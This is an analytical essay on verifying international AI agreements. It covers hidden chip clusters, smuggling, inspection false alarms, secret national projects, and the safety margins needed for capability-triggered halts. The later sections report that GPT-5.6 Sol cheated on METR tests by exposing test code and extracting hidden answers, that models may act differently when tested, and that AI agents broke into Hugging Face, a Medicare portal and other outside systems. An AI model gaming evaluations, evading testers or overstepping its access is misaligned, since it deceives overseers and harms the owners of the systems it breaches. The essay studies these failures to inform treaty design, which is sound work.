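Another way to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be is to count the chips that nobody can account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers, whom it counts as one group, and about 3.4 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

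Most of the 3.4 million are probably not hidden. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the Nvidia chips in this category. The category also includes companies such as Tesla, which has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate of a million missing chips is about as large as a single bookkeeping error. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April its analysts found they had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which inflated that category by around a million H100-equivalents. With a similar error, inspectors working from similar sales figures could miss a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips, or infer a hundred that don't exist.

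Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its ownership figures don't identify the country where the chips are located. A government could also take over chips from a well-known company and move them to a secret site. A million is a reasonable guess at how many chips have no known owner, but a determined government could hide more.

Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can disappear from official records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

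The estimate starts from indictments and news reports, which allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers adjusted this figure for allegations that might be false and for undetected smuggling. They assumed that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%, which is the main reason the range is so wide. They made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000, though both depend on rough guesses about activity that people were trying to conceal.

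Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total alleged smuggling. Either a few large schemes did most of the smuggling, or small ones mostly escape notice. The second would be more worrying for an AI treaty, because a small shipment can equip a small hidden cluster. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, found Chinese sellers offering servers in lots that averaged around 1,200 chips, which is roughly the size at which satellites stop being much help in finding a data centre.

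Customs records can reveal some of this trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference suggests that Malaysia's export records omitted more than $3 billion worth of chips, but it doesn't show which buildings the chips went to.

Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres. Their buyers had to hide them from American export officials, but selling them inside China is legal. Inspectors under a treaty might find them by visiting those data centres, unless a government had already collected them for a secret project.

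Completing a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year takes about 79,000 H100s, so even 290,000, the lowest figure in Epoch AI's range, could complete three such runs at once. A shortage of unrecorded chips would therefore not prevent a country from breaking any of the four proposed limits. Housing and powering the chips without being discovered would be harder than obtaining them.

### False alarms among ordinary buildings

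A search for hidden data centres will also flag some innocent ones. *How to Catch a GPU* uses 2023 estimates by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites would produce 3 to 13 false alarms among those above 10 MW and 100 to 300 among those above 0.1 MW.

Inspectors could investigate 13 flagged sites in a few weeks, but investigating 300 would be much harder because the draft ban allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any country. If a third of those 300 sites were in one country, inspectors would need two to five years to visit them all. In that time, a cluster of 1,000 chips could complete dozens of runs of 10^24 FLOP.

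Inspectors may not need a test for the larger data centres. Visiting each of the 1,325 once a year would take less than half the number of inspections the IAEA already makes, but visiting 30,000 data centres would take about ten times the IAEA's number.

These counts include only buildings that someone has identified as data centres, and Pilz and Heim's figure for the larger ones is probably too low because it omits some company-owned and Chinese sites. A facility disguised as a warehouse would not be counted, so inspectors would have to search ordinary buildings too. In a country with a million buildings of suitable size, a search that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 10,000 false alarms.

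Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by investigating only buildings that look suspicious in both satellite images and electricity records. If each test wrongly flagged 1% of innocent buildings, and their mistakes were independent, both would flag only one innocent building in 10,000, or about 100 of the million buildings. But if each test detected half of the small hidden data centres, requiring both would catch only a quarter of them. The tests also wouldn't be fully independent in practice. A cold-storage warehouse has large cooling units and draws power all night, so it would tend to look suspicious on both.

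## How much computing power would make a secret national project dangerous

A government that hid enough chips for one illegal training run could use them for years to run experiments, find better methods and train a series of increasingly capable models. The danger would depend on how fast the project advanced and how far ahead everyone else was, and the size of its largest training run is a poor guide to either.

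The most detailed public attempt to estimate that speed is in *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario describes a course of action called Plan A, which the group recommends rather than predicts.

In Plan A, the United States and China trace nearly all the world's AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and agree on a ceiling for AI capability. They raise the ceiling together until the mid-2030s, pause when AIs are about as able as the best human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040. This is close to a capability-triggered halt whose trigger rises over time. Plan A assumes that China will cheat if it can, so it estimates how far a secret project would get.

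### What the authors assume

If China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carries out its side competently, China could obtain an estimated 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% confidence) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The central estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection. In the branch of the scenario where China attempts a secret project, it uses about 500,000. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development, so legal research has about 200 times as much computing power as the secret project.

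Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the hidden share higher, at 1.5%, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). That would be 3 million chips in 2029. He reports that even with that many, the project would need "north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival.

It is plausible that a secret project could have half a million hidden chips. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is higher than that, although those chips will be old by 2029.

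The danger also depends on the models the project starts with. The deal in the scenario begins about a year before AIs can take over the programming at AI companies, so a secret project would start with models that help human researchers but can't replace them. According to the paper, a deal that began later would be much more worrying, because a government could then hide copies of models able to do the research themselves. The number of chips available to run those copies would matter much more than the number of human researchers the government had recruited.

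### Why a project with few chips would be slow

Developers improve AI by training larger models and by finding better methods, and both take computing power. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers have to test it at several scales. A project with a two-hundredth of the computing power can test fewer ideas, and only on smaller models.

A secret project with 500,000 H100s would still be large by the standards of 2025. At the speed used in the earlier calculations, those chips would perform about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for 95 training runs the size of GPT-5's. They could exceed even the 10^27 limit in Aguirre's and Miotti's proposals within two months. Plan A can treat such a project as tolerable only because it expects legal AI to be far ahead of the project by 2029.

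How slow it would be depends on how strongly the speed of research depends on computing power. A simple formula shows this, though it is not the authors' own model. For research that the legal companies could do in one year:

years the secret project needs = (legal research chips / hidden chips)^s

If *s* is 1, research speed is proportional to the number of chips. If *s* is 0, chips make no difference. With 100 million legal research chips, the formula gives:

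| Value of *s* | 500,000 hidden chips | 1.5 million | 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 67 years | 33 years |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| 0.3 | 5 years | 3.5 years | 3 years |

The authors expect that without a deal, companies would reach superintelligence in 2030, one to two years after the start of 2029. If they took two years, every figure in the table would double. A delay of more than a decade is plausible if *s* is around 0.5, but hard to defend if it is 0.3. So *s* matters at least as much as the number of hidden chips. Researchers can't easily measure it, because companies with more chips also tend to have more staff, money and data.

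The formula leaves out two things that would help the secret project. Its own AIs might speed up its research as they improved, and it could copy ideas from outside. The formula also leaves out something that would hurt the project, which is that chips wear out and it would have trouble replacing them.

### The chance of discovery over many years

A slow project also has to stay secret for longer. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the scenario's estimate that a secret project has less than a 10% chance of victory, which requires staying undetected and advancing fast enough.

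If inspectors and spies have a 10% chance of discovering the project in any one year, it has a 23% chance of surviving for 14 years and a 59% chance of surviving for five. If the annual chance is 20%, those figures fall to 4% and 33%, so a project that needs 14 years would probably fail even if its research went well. Keeping a five-year project's chance of survival below 10% would require an annual chance of discovery of about 37%.

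The authors are very confident that no secret project would remain by 2040, because they expect better lie detectors and ways to inspect computers without exposing private data. They think discovery is very likely even without these inventions, but are less sure. Members of their team had different intuitions about secret projects, and the authors remain substantially uncertain.

The authors conclude that such a project would not be worth attempting. The commenter who quotes the 10% figure disagrees, arguing that China might sign the agreement mainly to slow the United States down and would benefit from that whether or not its secret project succeeded. This is a good reason to expect cheating, but it doesn't make the cheating more likely to succeed. A government that valued the slowdown would also risk losing it, since discovery of the project could end the agreement.

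### When fewer legal chips make hidden ones more dangerous

Some critics of Plan A would rather limit the number of chips than restrict research into better methods. One of them, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, estimates that heavy restrictions on chip supply alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the scenario's authors considers this approach one of about five plans that compete with Plan A.

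But a hidden stock of chips of a given size matters more as the legal stock shrinks. The authors think 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, but might give it a real one if governments had dismantled the chip industry. If there were 100 million legal research chips, the hidden stock would be a thousandth as large, and at an *s* of 0.5 the project would need about 32 years to match one year of legal research. If only a million legal chips were left, it would be a tenth as large, and the project would need about three years. This fits Wiesner's argument that the importance of cheating depends on its size relative to the arsenal.

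A critic replied that neither government would dare to cheat after such drastic measures, and that espionage would have more than a 70% chance of exposing a secret project. The response was that each country could still gain power by building a slightly stronger AI than the agreement allowed. Fear of AI might lead both countries to choose a lower limit, but each would still have a reason to exceed it.

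A secret project's share of the world's computing power also stops being a useful guide to its danger if one model could cause a catastrophe on its own. A superintelligence that escaped human control would be just as dangerous even if the rest of the world had 200 times as many chips as its builder.

### How better methods shrink the dangerous size

Astral Codex Ten warns that as chips and training methods improve, models that now need city-sized data centres might one day need only the equipment of a university laboratory. No agreement that relies on tracking chips could work then, because anyone might hide a few scattered machines.

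How soon this could happen depends on how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance falls, and published estimates differ widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that it falls threefold a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated about sixfold, and a MIRI researcher estimated between 16-fold and 60-fold.

The table applies these rates to a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025. It shows how much computation it would take to train an equally capable model two years later.

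| Yearly reduction | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a one-year run | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 | 40,000 | Never |
| 3-fold | 6 × 10^25 | 4,400 | 5.7 |
| 6-fold | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1,100 | 3.5 |
| 16-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 155 | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.4 × 10^23 | 11 | 1.5 |

At first a violator would need 40,000 chips, and satellites could probably find a site of that size if nobody disguised it. After two years at even the slowest rate, 4,400 chips would be enough, fewer than the 10,000 or so that satellites can find. At the fastest rate, 11 would be enough. Under the draft ban, a cluster that small needs no registration, and a run of 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP is below the legal threshold for training a new model. The owner would still need permission for the run, but could stay within both of the ban's main limits.

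### Why the estimates differ

Ho and colleagues studied how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. Even within that period, their data are consistent with a rate of improvement anywhere from about twofold to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's later estimate uses a wide range of capability tests, so it can include improvements that barely affect text prediction, such as post-training that makes a model better at solving problems.

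The MIRI estimate is about how quickly later developers can use little computing power to reproduce a capability that has already been demonstrated. These developers know the capability is possible and can train their model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's training run then contributes to the result but doesn't count towards the size of the new run. Comparing the models trained with the least computing power at each date also favours developers who focused on doing well in the tests.

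The fastest rate may not continue for two years. A model trained with 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP would have used less than half the computation of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and small models can't store as many facts as large ones. Still, the two ends of the MIRI range differ 14-fold after two years, which is too much uncertainty for negotiators to fix a limit far in advance.

### Whether progress would continue under a halt

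All these rates come from years in which companies trained increasingly large models and published many of their methods. A halt would remove some of the conditions that made these rates possible. One participant in the Plan A discussion says that about 90% of progress in methods depends on the scale of computing. Taken literally, a freeze on scale would slow a threefold yearly improvement to about 1.12-fold. The compute needed for the example run would then fall only from 5 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. If methods instead improved by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes under the draft ban, it would fall to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

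Plan A allows legal computing to keep growing, so progress that depends on scale could continue. It would restrict research into dangerous methods and let AI advance mainly through additional chips, because a secret project can copy a published method but not a chip. But it would also make AI research public, which would let a secret project read all of it. The purpose of publication is to let countries see what others are doing and to give companies less reason to race for methods they couldn't keep to themselves.

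Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion fears that researchers will find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He proposes restricting publication by law, as the United States has long done with military radar, and keeping American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories at all times. Someone points out in reply that both governments would then learn of the method and could secretly use it. The restrictions might keep the method from companies and criminals, but not from the two countries most able to run a large secret project.

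A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog raises a similar objection about hardware. The commenter expects analog computers, which calculate with physical processes instead of digital arithmetic, to become a million to ten billion times more efficient than present chips at the same tasks, and to start spreading between 2030 and 2035. Even at the lower figure, a single device could match the 500,000 chips in the scenario while using no more power than one or two H100s, so counting H100s would be almost useless. But the commenter bases this on laboratory examples, which may not work at scale, and inspectors could watch the factories that the new devices would need.

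### Catching up with known models or passing them

A secret project catches up when its model can do what some known model already does, and it passes the frontier when its model can do more than any known one. The shrinking sizes in the table show only how much computing power it takes to catch up. None of the rates measures how fast an isolated project could discover a new capability.

Under a ban like the MIRI draft, catching up to existing models usually matters little because the ban lets people keep using them. The main exception is a capable model that its owner has kept private. A rival that secretly reproduced it would remove the owner's advantage, which could upset the balance between the two countries even though no new capability had been created.

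A violation becomes significant when a secret project passes the legal frontier, and a ban keeps that frontier fixed. Suppose a dangerous system required a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the size of the 2025 example. The 500,000 hidden chips could finish that run in under ten months, even without better methods. A project of this size would therefore be an emergency under a ban that froze AI at the level of 2025. Plan A argues that the world could live with the same project for a decade, because under its proposal the legal frontier would keep advancing.

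That protection weakens when Plan A reaches its pause in the mid-2030s. From then on, a slow secret project would be gaining on legal models that no longer improve. It could also learn from those models, which the plan makes available to everyone in the world. Plan A relies on better detection to find the project before it overtakes them.

Under a triggered halt, a country may legally catch up to the trigger. One commenter imagines a halt at the level of Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Chinese developers could then build an equivalent, and the United States would lose its lead. If the agreement later collapsed, many more developers would be ready to go past the trigger than when it began. Governments might care a great deal about this when deciding whether to sign, but catching up would not violate the agreement.

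A violation matters if it goes far enough past the trigger to use up the safety margin. A secret project could openly train a legal model to just below the trigger, then copy it to a hidden site and continue training there. It would need only enough computation for the rest of the training, which could be far less than training the model from scratch would take. A project with far fewer than 500,000 chips might be able to do this.

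## How large a measurement error matters when a capability triggers the halt

A country does not violate a capability-triggered halt by training a model to just below the trigger, however much computation it uses. The halt fails if a model passes the trigger and nobody recognises this in time. That can happen even when the developer is honest and the site is inspected, because a test may underestimate the model's capabilities.

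### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes an agreement of this kind. Barten's group, the Existential Risk Observatory, outlined it in *Time* in 2024 as a pause that begins when government testers find the risks of AI unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover civilian and military models, and it would need the United States and China as members to be effective.

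Developers may exceed the treaty's threshold for training computation, which only determines which models need an audit. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan, would set the threshold and revise it as training methods improve. Scholefield and colleagues don't choose a number, but the earlier proposals they review would start regulating models somewhere between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP.

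Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test each model during its development, at intervals the institutes approve. The testers would have at least partial access to the model's inner workings, so they could judge it by more than its answers. The institutes could also require a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a stated level. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, governments would have to make sure its development paused.

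Scholefield and colleagues let the institutes decide which risks are unacceptable. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose such a risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Sometimes testers will be unable to reach either conclusion, as OpenAI was with one of its own models for most of August 2026. Negotiators would have to decide whether training may continue while the result is unclear.

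Each government would also have to rely on the other's test results, because its own institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on domestic models. China has no official national institute, but five Chinese organisations together do similar work. Scher and Thiergart suggest using secure areas on AI chips to prove, without exposing the model's secrets, that the tested model is the one the developer is training. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

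### How far below the danger point to set the trigger

Suppose a model's capability doubles every four months. The institutes test it every two months and need another month to decide on a halt and enforce it. Their tests may show only half of its true capability.

The worst case is a model that scores just below the trigger. Its true capability could be almost twice the trigger already. It then improves for two months before the next test and for one more month while officials decide. Three months of growth multiplies its capability by 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. When training stops, the model is therefore at about 3.4 times the trigger, so the trigger has to be at least 3.4 times below the point where danger begins. The general rule is:

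safety margin = 2^((months between tests + months to decide) / months per doubling) × measurement error

The measurement error here is the factor by which the true capability may exceed the test result.

A twofold error is realistic even when a test goes fairly well. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, the estimate was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Each end of the range differs from the estimate by a factor of slightly more than two.

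The next table assumes, for illustration, that danger begins at a time horizon of 100 hours. The other assumptions are unchanged.

| Measurement error | Safety margin | Trigger | Growth from trigger to danger point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 59 hours | 3 months |
| 2-fold | 3.4 | 30 hours | 7 months |
| 3.5-fold | 5.9 | 17 hours | 10 months |
| 24-fold | 40 | 2.5 hours | 21 months |

The last column shows roughly how much progress the parties give up if the tests are accurate. If a test overrates a model twofold, a 30-hour trigger stops a model whose true horizon is 15 hours, which is 11 months away from danger. Governments that want to use AI for as long as it is safe will therefore resist a large margin.

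More frequent tests reduce the margin only a little. Monthly tests would lower it from 3.4 to 2.8. Halting training as soon as a test reached the trigger, before officials decided, would lower it by the same amount. Doing both would lower it to 2.4. The margin can't fall below 2 unless the tests become more accurate.

The formula also assumes steady growth. A developer might make a sudden advance, or deliberately do most of its training just after a test. The institutes could guard against this by testing after a fixed amount of training computation instead of a fixed number of months.

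Even a margin of 3.4 would not catch every model. METR's later estimates have 95% ranges, so there is about a one-in-40 chance that the true value is above the top of the range. If ten developers each brought a model close to the trigger, and the errors were independent, there would be a 22% chance that at least one model's true value exceeded its score by more than the margin.

Task length is only an illustrative measure of danger. Nobody has established that a model becomes dangerous at 100 hours, and being good at long software tasks is at most indirectly related to doing harm. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is likely to be safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

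### A model that cheated on the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests its final answer had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

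| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

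Each way of scoring attempts that involved cheating has a defect. Counting them as failures underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. If the trigger measured the ability to break into computer systems, some of the cheating would itself be evidence of that ability.

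Suppose negotiators had allowed for a twofold error and set the trigger at 30 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a measured horizon of 11.3 hours, would not have triggered the halt. If its true horizon was 270 hours, it would have been at almost three times the assumed danger point of 100 hours. To protect against an error this large, negotiators would have needed a trigger of 2.5 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was already above that in 2025, so the halt would probably have begun before anyone trained GPT-5.6 Sol.

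The true error was probably smaller than 24-fold. METR concluded from the long-term trend and from other test scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. It also concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. These conclusions are reasonable, but a triggered halt could not safely rely on the same evidence. A long-term trend is a poor guide to a model that breaks the trend, and some of the test scores came from the company whose training the halt would stop.

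OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Public testers under a treaty would need the right to publish findings that a developer disliked.

A treaty could require testers to repair the tasks and repeat the test whenever cheating made a large difference to the result. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so rewriting them might help. At the assumed rate of growth, a month's delay increases the required margin by a factor of about 1.2, so a month spent improving the tests would be worthwhile if it reduced the measurement error by more than about 16%.

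The parties would also have to agree on the scoring before seeing any results. The United States maintained its mistaken charge about Soviet nuclear tests for about three years, and two governments could argue much longer over a 24-fold difference.

### A score that depends on the test software

A *harness* is the software that gives a model its task, passes on its actions and determines what it can remember. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, got very different results with two harnesses on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that humans can solve in every case, and the player has to work out the rules.

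ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with another harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The higher-scoring test also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Testers therefore can't assume that an expensive test has brought out a model's full ability.

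The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred setup even with its reasoning setting at "none". That is 34 points above its best result in the standard setup. If an agreement had set the trigger at 80%, whether training could continue would have depended on which setup was used.

Testers can measure progress only if they keep the harness the same. Astra's 99.9% has been widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, which produced the 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%. Institutes would therefore need one fixed harness to measure how fast models were improving, and the best available harness to check whether a model had reached the trigger. ARC Prize plans to publish results for both kinds of harness.

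The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% does not give a measurement error for the margin formula. Dividing one score by the other gives a factor of 1.6, but a score near 100% can't rise much further, however capable the model is. ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test for danger. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a more recent attempt to measure the model, was limited by the same ceiling effect. It estimates a time horizon of between 8 minutes and one hour, a more than sevenfold range, for tasks that Astra has to do without first writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for the earlier GPT-5.5, which made it harder to fit a reliable curve to the results.

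The researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict when models would reach this level. Their median forecast was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, but Astra's estimated range was already above that in 2026. Negotiators could be wrong about growth as well as measurement. If capability doubled every two months instead of four, the margin in the first example would have to be 5.7 instead of 3.4.

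### Ability that testers discover later

Testers can also underrate a model because nobody has yet found the best way to use it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public version of the test with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of long games, so the model kept having to work out the rules again. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised the earlier moves, the model scored 38.3% with the same weights.

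OpenAI had an interest in finding a better result for its own model, but the explanation is plausible, and Astra's scores show a similar effect. Under a treaty, a developer who knew of such settings would have the opposite incentive and could leave them out of a test that might stop its training. Testers who used a generic harness might not notice.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that might cause severe harm, treats the result of any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI therefore plans to reassess its tests as methods improve. A treaty would need a similar rule for models that had already passed, because a better harness could push one of them over the trigger without further training.

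Halting training does not end these improvements either. If people later tripled the capability of a halted model, the margin would have to be about tenfold, rather than 3.4-fold, to keep the model below the danger point. The threefold gain in the puzzle score shows that large improvements can happen, but not how much a more dangerous ability would grow.

Testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, so a tester using the ordinary version could mistake refusal for inability. OpenAI's rules already call for a version that rarely refuses, and METR received such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this as a limitation of some of its results.

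### How OpenAI handled a real threshold

OpenAI's framework has two main danger levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

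Under this halt, development can resume once the standard exists. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, public institutes would decide whether the risk was acceptable.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, after tests in the preceding days, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and let other work continue. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to a separate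 incident, in which another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after introducing new safety requirements for it. Four days later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached Critical and that OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient for release. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that release had begun. The public could use Astra, but only a smaller group had access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

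OpenAI says this followed its rule, because it had strengthened its safeguards before declaring the threshold crossed. But OpenAI had written the rule, run most of the tests and decided which safeguards were sufficient. In 2025 it had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework.

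The decision required judgement as well as test scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. But OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In further expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. Someone still had to decide whether these serious abilities extended to "many" critical systems.

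Tests also differed on how much more capable Astra was than GPT-5.6 Sol. The software developer Simon Willison gives Sol's ExploitBench score as 78.5%, so Astra's score could be at most 1.3 times as high. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 harder challenges, 2.5 times as many as Sol's 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. A treaty that relied on ExploitBench alone could have led to a serious underestimate of how quickly this ability was growing.

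OpenAI took 25 days to go from first suspicion to a finding, close to the one month assumed in the margin calculation. But OpenAI was judging its own model and did not have to persuade a foreign government. If an international decision took six months and training continued throughout, the margin would rise from 3.4 to 8. It is unclear how long Astra had been at the Critical level before the August tests.

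A treaty could allow for such delays by halting at High and treating Critical as the danger point. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about six months before it suspected that Astra was Critical. The worked example requires seven months between the trigger and the danger point, so with the same tests and rate of growth, such a treaty might have halted development slightly too late.

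## Unreported models and late reports in 2026

All of these calculations assume that somebody outside the company soon learns what a new model can do. But the developer usually runs the first tests and sees the results long before anyone else. In 2026 several AI companies were slow to find out what their own systems had done, or slow to tell the people affected. These events show how long an important fact can stay inside an AI company, though most were break-ins by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools on their own) rather than cases of a model reaching a stated capability. None of them broke a treaty, because no treaty required a report.

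### Four break-ins

| Event | Date | Developer's discovery | Notice to victims or authorities | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic models break into outside systems during tests | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google model breaks into outside systems during a test | May | Unclear | Unclear | By late September |
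| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the breach first | 16 July (breach), late July (OpenAI's role) |

Anthropic's disclosure came three to four months after its earliest break-in. The evidence on Google is thinner. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the small Ukrainian news site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's break-ins began earlier. In both cases, it is unclear how much of the delay passed before the company knew about the break-ins.

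The Hugging Face attack came to light much faster because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced the breach three days after the attack ended, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. The Australian government had not noticed the Medicare breach when OpenAI reported it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying an investigation would examine why.

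A model that crosses a capability trigger may not have harmed anyone yet, so there may be no victim to report it. The reporting delay could therefore be closer to that in the Medicare case than to that in the Hugging Face case. The table also leaves out any break-in that a developer has still not found or disclosed, so typical delays may be longer than those listed.

### How the Medicare delay built up

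OpenAI's agent had been asked to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. There it found a way to run its own instructions on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

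Albanese dated the breach to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to 10 September, 84 days apart. But in Australian time the agent gained access in the early hours of 19 June, so the delay was 83 days.

For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had evidence of the breach but apparently didn't know about it. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told Australia. According to the Bot Mutiny blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company did the review because of the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the breach might have stayed unknown for longer.

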